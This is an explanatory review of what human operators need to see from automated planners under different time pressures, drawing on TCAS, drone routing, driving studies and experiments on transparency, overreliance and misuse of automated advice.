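# What human operators need to see from automated planners, from seconds to decades

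## Automated planners, their operators and the meaning of time horizon

An automated planner is software that chooses a sequence or schedule of actions to reach a goal under constraints. Organisations use planners to route drones, schedule a spacecraft's daily activities, keep air traffic within airspace capacity, and compare infrastructure investments over decades. In most of these settings, a human operator is accountable for the result. The operator approves, supervises or overrides the planner's output, and needs some view of what the software proposes and why.

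Suppose a flood-response team wants a thermal image of a damaged bridge. Drone A is 3 km from the bridge and has an ordinary camera. Drone B is 8 km away and has a thermal camera and a full battery that lasts 30 minutes. These facts are the initial state. The goal is to get the thermal image and return the drone to its pad. The actions are flying along a route and taking an image. The constraints are that no drone may enter the airspace over a hospital helipad, which lies on the straight line between drone B and the bridge, and that every drone must land with at least 20 per cent of its battery. The cost of a plan is its flight time in minutes.

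Drone B flies a kilometre a minute and can pass the helipad to the north (10 km) or to the south (12 km). Taking the image adds two minutes. Flying north of the helipad both ways takes 10 + 2 + 10 = 22 minutes and leaves 27 per cent of the battery. Flying out by the north and back by the south takes 24 minutes and leaves exactly 20 per cent. Flying south both ways takes 26 minutes and leaves 13 per cent, which breaks the battery rule. The planner returns the 22-minute plan, the shortest that satisfies the constraints.

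*The Emerging Landscape of Explainable Automated Planning & Decision Making* (Chakraborti, Sreedharan and Kambhampati, 2020) gives a general definition of a plan, based on a transition function δ that takes an action and a state and returns the next state and the cost of the transition. A plan π = ⟨a₁, …, aₙ⟩ is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to the goal, and its cost is the sum c₁ + … + cₙ. The optimal plan has the lowest cost. Some planners instead return a policy, which assigns an action to every state, so drone B would have an instruction for a headwind as well as for calm air.

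The operator then accepts, changes or rejects the plan. Checking the arithmetic is a poor use of the operator's time, since the software does it better, but the operator can add knowledge that the problem description lacks, such as that a crane went up beside the northern route this morning. Sileno, Boer and van Engers (2018) give a starker example in *The Role of Normware in Trustworthy and Explainable AI*. If a planner is told to catch the most fish with the least effort, the best plan it finds may be to fish with bombs. The search works correctly in this case, but whoever wrote the goal assumed, without stating it, that the fish should survive the season. In the paper's scheme, a person sets the goals, then rechecks the finished plan using coarser knowledge that covers more space and time, and adds a constraint where the plan would do harm. This is a position paper with no experiment,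 but it correctly identifies what the operator can contribute.

### Three lengths of time

"Time horizon" can mean any of three quantities. The planning horizon is how far into the future the plan reaches. Decision time is how long the operator has to accept, change or reject the planner's output. If the software acts unless someone objects, decision time is how long people have to object. Feedback delay is how long it takes for the result of the decision to become visible.

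Drone B's planning horizon is 22 minutes. The operator might have five minutes to decide while the drone sits on its pad, or a few seconds if a new obstacle forces a change of route in mid-air. The image arrives after about 12 minutes, and the battery reading comes at landing, after 22.

All three of these are short, but they do not always lengthen together. The board of a water company might vote on a thirty-year investment plan in a one-hour meeting. The planning horizon is thirty years, the decision time is an hour, and the drought that would test the plan may come in year twenty or not at all. The company's staff may have spent a year on the same plan, so the decision time for a single plan depends on who is deciding and when. Decision time can also be longer than the planning horizon. An emergency shutdown sequence in a chemical plant runs for seconds, but engineers may argue over it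 for months before they install it.

Driving has the same mismatch. Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau, in *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, describe a driver and car as several simultaneous control loops. Setting the destination and the criteria for the drive takes minutes, mostly before departure, and governs the whole trip. Holding speed and lane position is continuous, with a typical duration of under a second. Drivers notice at once when they drift out of lane, but can only loosely estimate their progress towards the destination. The loops also disturb one another. For example, a new arrival time can lead to riskier manoeuvres.

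Air traffic managers do some of their deliberation in advance. Under EUROCONTROL's *ATFCM Operations Manual* (2025), the handbook for balancing traffic against airspace capacity across Europe, they can agree on measures a week or more ahead and draw on them on the day itself. They can then choose a measure quickly because much of the debate has already happened. Feedback comes soon after, when analysts compare the outcome that managers anticipated with the delays and detours that aircraft actually had. With the fishing plan, the catch is visible the same afternoon but the ruin of the fishery takes years, so the early feedback makes the plan look better than it is.

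### "Tactical" and "strategic"

Practitioners tend to label horizons with words instead of numbers, which gives their order but not their length. The driving row below follows J. A. Michon's 1985 division of the driver's task, as Hollnagel and colleagues report it, with typical durations added. The air traffic row follows EUROCONTROL. The other three rows give ordinary usage, which varies between organisations. Among these, public policy has no standard definition of the terms.

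| Field | "Tactical" | "Strategic" |
|---|---|---|
| Driving | A manoeuvre, such as overtaking: seconds | Planning the trip: minutes to hours of travel |
| Air traffic management | The day of operations | Seven days or more before the day of operations |
| Military command | Battles and engagements: hours to days | The aims of a war and the means for it: months to years |
| Mars rover operations | Activities for the next Martian day or few days | Route and science aims for the coming weeks and months |
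| Public policy | Programmes and budgets: months to a year or so | Long-term direction: years to decades |

The gap in the European flow managers' row is a "pre-tactical" phase, which covers the six days before the flights. Even within aviation, the same terms can refer to different time spans. *Transparent Path Planning For Uncrewed Air Traffic Management* (Zou, 2025) uses "tactical" for rerouting drones around crewed aircraft near an airport, a matter of minutes at most. ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, uses "strategic planning" in an example in which an airline negotiates its departures six months in advance.

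"Operational" is even more confusing, because it means the lowest level in Michon's scheme, steering and braking, but the level between tactics and strategy in military doctrine. Two specialists can agree that a planner supports "operational decisions" while thinking of different kinds of machine. Stating the three times in seconds, days or years avoids this confusion.

### What an operator can see of a plan

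Transparency is information that lets an operator understand what a planner is doing, why, and what will follow. An explanation is an answer to a question about a particular output. Zou compares transparency to a book open to everyone, and explanation to a teacher who adapts the contents to the pupil.

Chakraborti and colleagues reduce the questions to two, "Why this plan?" and "Why not that one?", where "that one" is the alternative the questioner has in mind. A good answer lets the questioner verify that the alternative fails or is no better than the proposed plan. For example, if the questioner asks why the plan doesn't send drone A, which is closer, the answer is that drone A has no thermal camera. If they ask why drone B doesn't return by the south, the answer is that the rules permit that route but it takes two minutes longer.

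Zou divides transparency into two kinds by purpose. Operational transparency is information on the automation's current state, goals, actions and effects, for use during operation. For drone B, that means its position, its route, the reason for the flight and the expected time of arrival. Engineering transparency is information on the automation's inner workings, from which a person builds a lasting understanding of how the software behaves. For drone B, it would include the routes the search explored, the time it calculated for each (22, 24 and 26 minutes) and the order in which it reached them.

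Zou places the constraints of the domain between the two, because they limit both the answer and the search for it. A display can show a drone's endurance as a battery gauge, or it can draw on the map the roughly elliptical region that the drone can cross and still reach its landing place. The ellipse is probably more useful for judging a route, since any acceptable route must lie inside it.

Chakraborti and colleagues sort explanations by audience. People who build and debug the algorithm need its details, while end users need explanations in terms of goals, actions and constraints. The results of Zou's survey of air traffic controllers and drone experts mostly fit this division. Respondents rated operational transparency as more useful in normal conditions, but the inner workings became more valuable to them when the routing failed. During a failure, then, operators temporarily want some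 of the detail that designers need. These were opinions about static scenarios, so they do not establish that the extra detail improves anyone's decisions.

Many later studies start from the Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model when deciding what a display should show. Chen, Procci and colleagues proposed this three-level model at the U.S. Army Research Laboratory in *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (2014), and their examples include a planner for several unmanned vehicles.

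| SAT level | What the operator sees | For the drone plan |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Current state, goals and proposed actions | Drone B, battery full, will fly north of the helipad both ways and photograph the bridge |
| 2 | Reasoning and constraints | Drone A lacks a thermal camera; the straight line crosses the helipad; a southern round trip breaks the battery rule |
| 3 | Projected outcomes, with their uncertainty | Image in 12 minutes, landing in 22; expected battery at landing 27 per cent, between 18 and 30 depending on the wind |

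On levels 1 and 2, the plan satisfies every constraint. But the range on level 3 dips below the 20 per cent minimum, so a careful operator might wait for the wind to drop.

Planners can show this information graphically instead of as text. Chen and colleagues describe a proposal by Kilgore and Voshell in which a vehicle's icon is larger the sooner it can arrive and more opaque the better it suits the task. Drone A would appear large and faint and drone B small and solid, so the operator could see at a glance why the nearer drone was not sent. Uncertainty is harder to show. A rise in the chance of success from 0.95 to 0.99 looks small, but it raises the odds about fivefold, from 19:1 to 99:1. Chen and colleagues suggest showing ranges or confidence limits instead of single probabilities, but concede that the literature is far from clear on what works best.

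### Awareness, workload, misuse and disuse

The SAT levels borrow from Mica Endsley's 1995 theory of situation awareness, which means perceiving what is happening, understanding it and anticipating what comes next. Unlike Endsley's levels, the SAT levels need not build on one another. Chen and colleagues suggest that an operator in a hurry may need only the proposed action and the projected outcome (levels 1 and 3), without the reasoning. They offer this as a plausible inference and report no test of it.

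The reason to leave information off a display is workload, the mental effort a task demands relative to what the operator has to spare. Every item takes time to read. Chen and colleagues expect workload to rise as transparency rises, though software can offset part of the increase by calculating things, such as the chance of success, that the operator would otherwise have to work out.

Better awareness matters because of the decisions that follow from it, and these can go wrong in two main ways. Misuse is accepting automated advice that is wrong. Disuse is rejecting advice that is right. The terms go back to Parasuraman and Riley (1997), and a study can express both as rates:

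misuse rate = wrong plans accepted ÷ wrong plans offered

disuse rate = right plans rejected ÷ right plans offered

If a planner offers 100 plans and 90 are right, an operator who approves everything makes 90 correct decisions. The misuse rate, the share of bad plans accepted, is 100 per cent, and the disuse rate, the share of good plans rejected, is zero. A second operator rejects eight of the ten bad plans and, by mistake, five of the good ones. This operator makes only three more correct decisions, but misuse falls to 20 per cent while disuse rises to about 6 per cent. If the ten bad plans would crash drones, the total number of correct decisions is close to useless as a measure of supervision. Chen and colleagues add another failure, in which the operator rightly distrusts a bad plan but devises another bad plan to replace it.

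Transparency should therefore help people match their trust in a planner to its reliability, so that both rates fall. If a planner is unreliable, an accurate display ought to lower trust in it.

Measuring either rate also requires knowing which plans were right. In a simulator, the experimenter knows this in advance. Nobody may ever know whether the water company's thirty-year plan was right, because the drought may never come, or may come after a later board has changed the plan. When feedback takes this long, operators can't learn from outcomes when to trust a planner, and researchers lose their usual way of telling whether a display helped.

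As these times lengthen, operators may need more, less or different information, and the answer may differ for decision time, planning horizon and feedback delay, so each has to be considered separately. More decision time probably leaves room for more information, as the suggestion about operators in a hurry implies. But a longer planning horizon widens the range on level 3 until a single projection means little, however long the operator studies it. Extra detail does not reliably help either. Chen and colleagues cite an air traffic experiment by Bass, Baumgart and Shepley (2013) in which a graphical display of uncertainty improved people's judgements, but adding projected flight paths did not significantly improve accuracy.

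## Decisions in seconds: how much information time pressure leaves room for

Suppose drone B has photographed the bridge and is about to fly home by the northern route when a rescue helicopter takes off and enters the corridor ahead. The planner proposes the southern route instead. In 20 seconds the drone will reach the point where the two routes part, so the operator's decision time is 20 seconds. Everything the operator does has to fit into it:

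noticing + reading + judging + acting ≤ decision time

Every second of reading is a second less for judging. The reading part is easy to estimate. Brysbaert (2019), in *How many words do we read per minute?*, pooled 190 studies with 18,573 participants and put the average silent reading rate for English non-fiction at 238 words a minute. The planner might offer this explanation, which has 60 words:

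> Return by the southern route. A rescue helicopter has entered the northern corridor and will cross the drone's path in about three minutes. Holding position until the corridor clears would use too much battery. The southern route is two kilometres longer, and the drone should land with 20 per cent battery, the minimum allowed, if the wind does not rise.

Reading the explanation takes 15 of the 20 seconds at the average rate, which leaves five for everything else. Most adults read between about 175 and 300 words a minute, so a fast reader would finish in 12 seconds and a slow one would still be reading when the drone reached the fork. Speaking the explanation would take almost the whole 20 seconds at the 183 words a minute Brysbaert gives for reading aloud.

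| What the operator gets | Time to take it in | Left of 20 seconds |
|---|---|---|
| The 60-word explanation, spoken | 20 s | 0 s |
| The 60-word explanation, on screen | 15 s | 5 s |
| "Return south: helicopter in northern corridor" | 1.5 s | 18.5 s |
| "Return south" | 0.5 s | 19.5 s |
| A familiar icon, such as an arrow pointing south | one glance, perhaps 0.5 s | 19.5 s |

The reading times for the short messages are lower limits, because reading rates are measured on continuous prose, whereas an operator has to look up from something else, find the message and remember what the symbol means. If noticing and acting take two seconds each and judging takes eight, a 20-second decision leaves eight seconds for reading, enough for about 32 words, and a 12-second decision leaves no time to read.

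Brevity can also change how people decide. In *Searching for information in a time-pressured setting*, Aminilari and Pakath gave people decision support as either text or images and used a payment scheme to put them under time pressure. The image users earned as much as the text users but used a faster, less accurate strategy.

A message that takes longer to read can be more useful. "Return south" leaves the operator more than 19 seconds for judging but gives them almost nothing to judge. Adding four words takes another second to read but makes it possible to check the map for a helicopter in the northern corridor, provided that the operator has time.

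### Collision avoidance: a command with almost no reason

Airliners carry a planner that works within such limits. The Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS), which pilots mostly call TCAS II after the equipment, tracks nearby aircraft through their transponders and plans a vertical escape if a collision looks possible. It works independently of air traffic control. It plans less than a minute ahead and uses the time left until the two aircraft are closest, rather than the distance between them. This makes sense because two jets approaching each other at a combined 900 knots cover 16 km in 35 seconds.

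The crew first gets a traffic advisory, a spoken "Traffic, traffic" and the other aircraft's position on a small display. According to SKYbrary, an online aviation safety library, it comes 15 to 48 seconds before the closest approach. An *ACAS Safety Letter* explains that the advisory prepares the crew for a possible command and helps them look for the other aircraft. The advisory does not permit them to do anything else. An *ACAS II Bulletin* describes a crew who stopped their descent because of a traffic advisory, and reminds pilots that the controller's instructions still apply at this stage.

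If the danger persists, the system issues a resolution advisory 15 to 35 seconds before the closest approach. This is a command, such as "Climb, climb", and the instruments show the vertical speed to fly. If both aircraft have the system, their computers coordinate so one crew hears "climb" and the other "descend".

According to *TCAS pilot training issues*, a briefing from the international federation of airline pilots' associations (IFALPA), the pilot has five seconds to start the manoeuvre and should accelerate at about a quarter of g until the aircraft climbs or descends at 1,500 feet a minute. If the system then changes the command, the pilot has 2.5 seconds to respond, and an increased or reversed command requires a third of g. The software calculates the escape on the assumption that pilots respond this way, so if the crew takes longer to think, the aircraft will not follow the calculated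 path.

An aircraft in level flight might get a command to climb or descend 25 seconds before its closest approach to another aircraft. If the pilot responds after five seconds, the aircraft takes about three more to reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet a minute, or 25 feet a second. It holds that rate for the remaining 17 seconds and moves about 460 feet up or down in total. If the crew first spent 15 seconds reading a 60-word explanation, it would move less than 90 feet.

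The crew gets the full action (SAT level 1), the other aircraft's position as a small part of the reasoning (level 2), and no projected outcome (level 3). The display does not show how far apart the two aircraft should pass or which other manoeuvres the software considered.

A command this short has to be unambiguous, but the system used to tell crews "Adjust vertical speed, adjust" when they needed to climb or descend more slowly. The phrase does not specify whether to increase or reduce the speed. Learmount's *Eurocontrol forced to reissue guidance on correct responses to anti-collision alerts* describes a near-collision in which the pilot of an Airbus A319 climbing to 26,000 feet heard this command and dramatically increased the rate of climb. EUROCONTROL's *TCAS II version 7.1* (2012), a briefing for pilots, lists such unintended opposite responses among the safety problems that led to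 a new version of the software. The designers corrected the misunderstanding by changing the command to "Level off, level off", which takes no longer to hear and still gives no reason.

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev passenger jet and a Boeing cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. The controller noticed late and told the Tupolev's crew to descend. Seconds later, the Tupolev's airborne collision avoidance system (ACAS) commanded a climb and the Boeing's commanded a descent. The Boeing's crew obeyed ACAS, the Tupolev's crew obeyed the controller, and both aircraft descended until they collided, killing all 71 people on board. The controller did not know about either ACAS command because the system did not send them to his screen.

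The Tupolev's crew had to choose between two contradictory commands, and neither came with a reason. "The other aircraft is descending on its own command" takes about three seconds to say and would have told them why descending was dangerous. No one can know whether it would have changed their decision. Such a message could also do harm, because a crew that knows what the other aircraft will do may start to improvise in response.

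The rules now settle in advance whether pilots should obey the collision-avoidance system or air traffic control. The UK Civil Aviation Authority's regulation *SERA.11014 ACAS resolution advisory (RA)* requires them to follow the system's advisory immediately, even if it contradicts the controller's instruction. According to a letter from ICAO, the advisories to the two aircraft complement each other, so a pilot who manoeuvres in the opposite direction may reduce the separation that the other crew is creating. Once a pilot reports following an advisory, the controller may not try to modify the manoeuvre.

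Pilots can learn this reason once on the ground and don't need to hear it again in flight. The regulation lets them refuse only if obeying would endanger the aircraft. This division of work is sensible because the crew can't recalculate the escape maneuver in five seconds but may know that their aircraft is damaged and can't climb.

### Driving: a reason of two words

Drivers of partly automated cars also have seconds to react, but they don't train for it as airline crews do, and no regulation requires them to follow the car's instructions. They usually still do some of the driving, so they need to know what is happening on the road as well as what the car is doing about it.

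Koo and colleagues tested this in a driving simulator with automatic braking (*Why did my car just do that?*, 2015). Just before the car braked, drivers heard what it was about to do ("The car is braking"), why ("Obstacle ahead"), or both. Drivers who heard only the action drove poorly. Those who heard only the reason drove better and liked the message more. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings, possibly because they had more to take in at a tense moment.

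This is compatible with the practice in aviation, where the pilot is told the action without a reason. The pilot has to carry out the manoeuvre, so needs to hear what it is. The simulated car braked by itself, and its driver could feel that. "Obstacle ahead" was useful because it directed the driver's attention to the road, and it was also very short. At 50 km/h, a car travels about 9 metres while a voice says two words, and more than 270 metres while it says sixty.

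The timing of such a message also matters to drivers. *Look who's talking now* (Du et al., 2019) tested 32 people in a simulated automated vehicle that explained its actions beforehand, afterwards, not at all, or beforehand with the option to approve or refuse them. Drivers trusted and preferred the vehicle more when it explained its actions beforehand, but their anxiety and mental workload did not differ. Higher trust is an improvement only if the vehicle is trustworthy, and neither simulator study measured how often drivers rejected a wrong action.

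### How time pressure changes the use of advice

Researchers usually test the effects of time pressure by giving people a task with an automated aid, making some of the aid's advice wrong, and shortening the time available. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft used a task very close to the drone example. Participants had to send the best uninhabited vehicle on each mission by accepting or rejecting the automation's advice. They had either 25 or 12 seconds to decide, using a display with higher or lower transparency.

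When people had 12 seconds to decide, they used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. More transparency improved accuracy, as it had in experiments that did not vary time pressure, such as *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*. It also raised trust and perceived usability, but it did not offset the harm from time pressure.

An invented example shows how both results can be true. Suppose people make 80 per cent of decisions correctly with a plain display and 25 seconds, transparency adds five points, and cutting the limit to 12 seconds takes away ten. At 12 seconds, they score 70 per cent with the plain display and 75 with the transparent one. Transparency helps at both limits, but it recovers only half of the ten points lost to the shorter one. An organisation that halves its operators' decision time can't expect a more informative screen to make up for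 the loss.

To find out whether people become worse at telling right from wrong, or merely more inclined to say yes, researchers use a measure called sensitivity. Rieger and Manzey (2022), in *Understanding the Impact of Time Pressure and Automation Support*, asked participants to search for target letters in a simulated medical image. Finding a target that is there is a hit, and reporting one that isn't there is a false alarm. Sensitivity is

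d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into the number of standard deviations from the middle of a normal curve. For example, z(0.50) is 0, z(0.90) is 1.28 and z(0.10) is −1.28. Someone with 90 per cent hits and 10 per cent false alarms has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.28 = 2.56. Someone with 97 per cent hits and 25 per cent false alarms seems more vigilant but has the same d′ of about 2.56. This person says "target" more readily and is no better at seeing one. Guessing gives a d′ of zero.

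The same formula works for judging plans if a hit means rejecting a wrong plan and a false alarm means rejecting a right one. The hit rate is then one minus the misuse rate, and the false-alarm rate is the disuse rate. The operator in the earlier example, who rejected eight of ten wrong plans and five of 90 right ones, has a d′ of about 2.4.

In both of Rieger and Manzey's experiments, time pressure reduced sensitivity when people searched without help, but not when they had a highly reliable aid. Participants had to move the mouse over the image to uncover it, so the researchers could record how much of it they inspected. They inspected less under time pressure, and less when they had the aid. The aid kept performance up because people followed its recommendations without checking thoroughly. But the person and the aid together always had lower sensitivity than the aid alone, so people must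 also have overruled some of its correct advice.

Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) measured a similar pattern in *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*. Their 129 participants saw pairs of faces for two, five or ten seconds and decided whether both photographs showed the same person. They then saw a simulated face recognition system's answer and could change their own. The instructions stated, truthfully, that the system was right in 92.3 per cent of cases.

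The system's verdicts raised average accuracy from 65.3 to 78.9 per cent, with the largest gain after two-second views. Participants changed their answer in 17.7 per cent of trials with two-second views, compared with 14.8 per cent with ten-second views. Yet they would have scored 92.3 per cent by always copying the system. When the system was wrong, people often gave up a correct answer, and how often they did so depended heavily on their confidence. Across all first answers on these trials, right or wrong, people switched to the system's verdict 33 per cent of the time when they had called their answer a guess and 6.7 per cent when they had been "definitely" sure.

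Hua and colleagues predicted that people would accept more of the system's errors after shorter views. On trials where the system was wrong, accuracy fell by 44 per cent after two-second views and by 31 per cent after ten-second views, but the difference was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors in each block of trials. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that time pressure does not change how often people accept a system's errors.

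*Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure* (Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues, 2023) reports a larger effect. Participants used logical rules to prescribe medicines to imaginary sick aliens. Some saw a recommendation from the start, and others had to give their own answer before they saw it. In both cases the recommendation came with a brief reason, such as an intermediate symptom that led to the medicine. The recommendation was the best medicine in 60 per cent of cases, an acceptable but inferior one in 20 per cent and wrong in 20 per cent. To create time pressure, the researchers gave each puzzle a 60-second countdown, which participants could overrun.

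In the second of two experiments, each of the 316 participants worked either with or without the timers throughout. Overreliance in the table is the share of wrong or inferior recommendations that people followed, so it is close to the misuse rate. Accuracy is a score from 0 to 1, with half a point for choosing the inferior medicine.

| Help | Accuracy, without → with timers | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
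|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| Recommendation first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 0.41 → 0.59 |
| Own answer first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 0.36 → 0.44 |

When the recommendation came first, people under time pressure followed 59 per cent of the faulty recommendations instead of 41 per cent. Their accuracy hardly changed, because they also saved effort on the many puzzles where the recommendation was good. A manager who looked only at accuracy and speed would miss the harm done by the timers.

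The other experiment, with 159 participants, did not find this significant increase. It tested the same people with and without timers, and those who had already worked under time pressure stayed fast after the timers were removed. Outside the laboratory, an operator who has learned to rush during busy periods may also keep rushing in quiet ones.

Asking people for their own answer first seems to protect them, although it added 14 seconds per puzzle under time pressure. Rieger and Manzey (2020), in *Human performance consequences of automated decision aids*, found something similar at much shorter times. Participants had 4.5 or 9 seconds to inspect an X-ray image of luggage. The shorter time reduced performance without the aid. It reduced performance with the aid by as much when the advice came before the inspection, but not when it came afterwards. This remedy is impractical for most planners,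 however, because an operator can't devise a route for drone B and compare it with the planner's in the few seconds it takes to form an opinion about an X-ray image.

The effect of time pressure on reliance also depends on which part of the time budget shrinks. Swaroop and colleagues summarise work by Cao and others in which people answered before they saw the advice. Less time to look at the problem did not consistently increase reliance. Less time to reconsider after the advice usually reduced it, presumably because people kept the answer they already had. People under pressure tend to keep the first answer they have, including the planner's proposal if they see that first.

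In *Stuck on Suggestions*, Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026) asked 28 trained pathology experts to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts worked alone first and with an AI's estimate two weeks later, with a time limit on half the images. In about 7 per cent of cases, wrong advice from the AI led an expert to abandon a correct assessment. This was no more frequent under the time limit, but the resulting estimates were further from the truth.

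When people give estimates on a scale, researchers can also measure how far they move towards the advice. If an expert first estimates 40 per cent, the AI estimates 60 and the expert settles on 50, the two estimates have had equal influence. Rosbach and colleagues found that the AI had nearly as much influence as the expert's own first estimate, and more under time pressure. More experienced participants depended on it less.

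### Whether a brief reason is worth the time

Someone who thinks that reasons are useless when only seconds remain can start with the reliability of the command. Let p be the share of commands that are right. An operator who checks each one rejects a share h of the wrong commands and, by mistake, a share f of the right ones. If both mistakes are equally costly, and rejecting a wrong command leads to a good outcome, checking beats automatic obedience only when

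h × (1 − p) > f × p

An operator who catches 80 per cent of wrong commands and rejects 5 per cent of right ones does better than one who always obeys only if more than about 6 per cent of commands are wrong. If time pressure means the operator catches only 50 per cent of wrong commands and rejects 10 per cent of right ones, checking is worthwhile only if more than about 17 per cent are wrong. With a planner that is right 99 times in 100, such an operator would do more harm than good by checking, and the seconds spent reading would add to the harm. In coordinated collision avoidance, rejecting a right command can itself cause a collision.

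The experiments partly support this. People working with a reliable aid did worse than the aid alone in the medical image and face matching tasks, and mostly did so in luggage screening. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), an experiment without time pressure, explanations from a language model increased people's reliance mostly on wrong predictions, and the most persuasive explanations also slowed people down.

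The inequality can also favour checking, because a reason that is quick to check can raise h or lower f. If "helicopter in northern corridor" lets the operator confirm good proposals at a glance, and f falls from 5 per cent to 1 per cent, checking becomes worthwhile once about 1.2 per cent of commands are wrong. Many planners are wrong more often than that, particularly when the problem description omits something about the situation. Organisations also have the most reason to keep an operator for these planners.

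People deciding in 12 to 25 seconds seem to have time to use some extra information. Tatasciore and Loft found that transparency improved the use of advice over that range, although people still did worse with 12 seconds than with 25. They compared displays with more and less transparency, however, and did not test adding a six-word reason to a command. A reason also seems to help only when it accompanies a command. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency*, Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues found that extra information improved decisions in a related vehicle task only when a recommendation came with it.

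The case for giving reasons is much weaker for shorter decisions. The face-matching system gave only "same" or "different", so its results can't show whether a reason would have helped people catch the errors. In Swaroop and colleagues' experiments, every recommendation came with a short reason, and under time pressure the people who saw it first still followed most of the faulty recommendations. Overreliance might have been even higher without reasons, but the experiments didn't test that. The best evidence for a reason at this timescale is that Koo and colleagues' two-word reason improved driving, but it helped people respond to a real obstacle, not overrule a false report of one. Designers have little ground for adding a reason to a reliable command when the operator has five seconds to act, at least until someone tests the command with and without a few words of reason at that speed and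 counts how many wrong commands people reject.

Teams can also fit more judgement into the time budget by doing some of the work beforehand. *Aligning Human-Agent Teamwork Plans With Human Factors in Time-Critical Decision Making* (Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn, 2026) gives six guidelines for teams of people and software in fields such as disaster response and defence. The paper, from the Dutch applied research organisation TNO, treats time as something a team should plan for.

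Three of the guidelines deal directly with limited reading time. Forecasts give a team more time by showing that a decision is coming. If the planner had predicted the rescue flight two minutes ahead, the operator could have read all 60 words and still had time to argue. Adaptive displays match the amount of information to the situation and people's attention, so the six-word message appears during the emergency and the long version when things are calm. Teams can also prepare "plays", which are like the set moves in a sports playbook, an idea that Neerincx and colleagues take from earlier work by Miller and others. Before take-off, the operator and the planner might agree that if the northern corridor closes, the drone returns by the south, provided that it can land with 20 per cent of its battery left. In flight, they then need only the play's name.

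Another guideline, from Neerincx and colleagues, is harder to follow in the time available. To keep trust in line with reliability, they recommend reflective dialogues, in which software prompts the operator to question its output and consider other interpretations. They suggest that these may be particularly valuable under time pressure, when people are likely to accept or reject advice uncritically. The 59 per cent in the alien experiment shows the need for such help, but 20 seconds is too short for a dialogue, since even answering first took people 14 seconds longer.

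The guidelines are based on a literature review and two expert workshops, with no new experiment. Even with a prepared play, the operator must also judge on the spot whether the situation is the one the team prepared for. If the helicopter is heading south, the agreed play sends the drone into its path, and the operator has the same 20 seconds to notice.

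## Decisions in minutes: judging a planner's recommendation

An operator who has a minute to decide can read a 60-word explanation in 15 seconds and spend most of the remaining time checking it against the map. The result then depends on whether the operator knows what to check and does so. Researchers study this with tasks like Tatasciore and Loft's, in which people choose between two unmanned vehicles with advice from a planner that is sometimes wrong. They vary how much of the planner's reasoning the screen shows. Many of these tasks allow a minute or less per decision, so they test the short end of this timescale.

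### One trial on three displays

In *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2023), participants had up to 60 seconds per mission. A map showed two vehicles and their routes, with three numbers for each vehicle: minutes to the destination, how easily others could discover it, and fuel use. Lower was better for all three, and their weights changed from mission to mission. Hazards marked on the map changed one of a vehicle's numbers, but only if they lay on its route. The better vehicle was the one whose advantages had the greater total weight.

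The example below follows these rules with invented figures.

| | Weight | Ground vehicle (Plan A) | Aerial vehicle (Plan B) | Better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes to destination | 20% | 20 | 26 | Ground |
| Discoverability | 40% | 50 | 30 | Aerial |
| Fuel | 40% | 40 + 10 for mud = 50 | 45 | Aerial |

The aerial vehicle wins by 80 per cent to 20. But if the planner misses the mud, it gives the ground vehicle a fuel figure of 40, counts it as better on time and fuel (20 + 40 = 60 per cent) and wrongly recommends it. How easily the participant can notice the error depends on the display.

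| Display | What the screen adds to the map | How the participant could find the mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Low (about SAT level 1) | The recommended vehicle, and a table with taller rows for heavier weights | Work out the whole problem from the map |
| Medium (about levels 1 and 2) | "Better" or "Poorer" for each vehicle on each quality, and bars with the planner's final figures | Recalculate the fuel figure and see that 40 should be 50 |
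| High (about levels 1, 2 and 3) | The original figures, the amount the planner added or subtracted, and a symbol for each hazard it considered | See that the fuel bar has no mud symbol although the map shows mud on the route |

The high display helps because it shows the calculation in the same symbols as the map, so the participant can compare the two instead of redoing the calculation. It does not warn the participant that the planner is wrong.

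Some mistakes don't change which plan is best, so someone who rejects every plan with a mistake in it will reject some good ones. If the mud added only 3 to the fuel figure, the ground vehicle would still use less fuel (43 against 45), and the recommendation would be right even though the planner had missed a hazard. Gegoff and colleagues therefore asked participants to judge the information and the plan separately.

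### What people do with the extra information

Early experiments simulated IMPACT, the planner for several unmanned vehicles that Chen and colleagues used to illustrate the SAT model. In *Intelligent Agent Transparency In Human-Agent Teaming For Multi-Uxv Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016), each participant used displays at three levels of transparency, and the software offered a first and second choice of plan for every mission. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews this experiment and a similar one, both about defending a base. With more transparency, participants accepted more of the right plans and rejected more of the wrong ones. Their workload did not rise, but in one experiment they took longer to respond.

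Those displays also showed uncertainty, such as doubt about how fog would affect a vehicle's speed. *Intelligent Agent Transparency* (2016), which evaluated another vehicle-management interface, reports that performance improved as transparency increased, but the interface seemed less usable when it showed uncertainty.

Later experiments, several of them from the University of Western Australia, found a more uneven benefit. Gegoff and colleagues tested 193 people, mostly students, on 120 missions each. The planner was reliable in either 65 or 90 per cent of missions, and people used either the medium or the high display. With the high display, they made correct decisions in 13.5 seconds on average instead of 18, and reported slightly lower workload. Their success rate on right plans rose from 88 to 94 per cent and no longer fell when the planner was less reliable.

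The paper interprets this as a reduction in disuse, but participants counted as successful only if they accepted the right plan and also judged correctly whether the information behind it was accurate. Some of the gain may therefore come from people who would have accepted the plan anyway and now understood it better.

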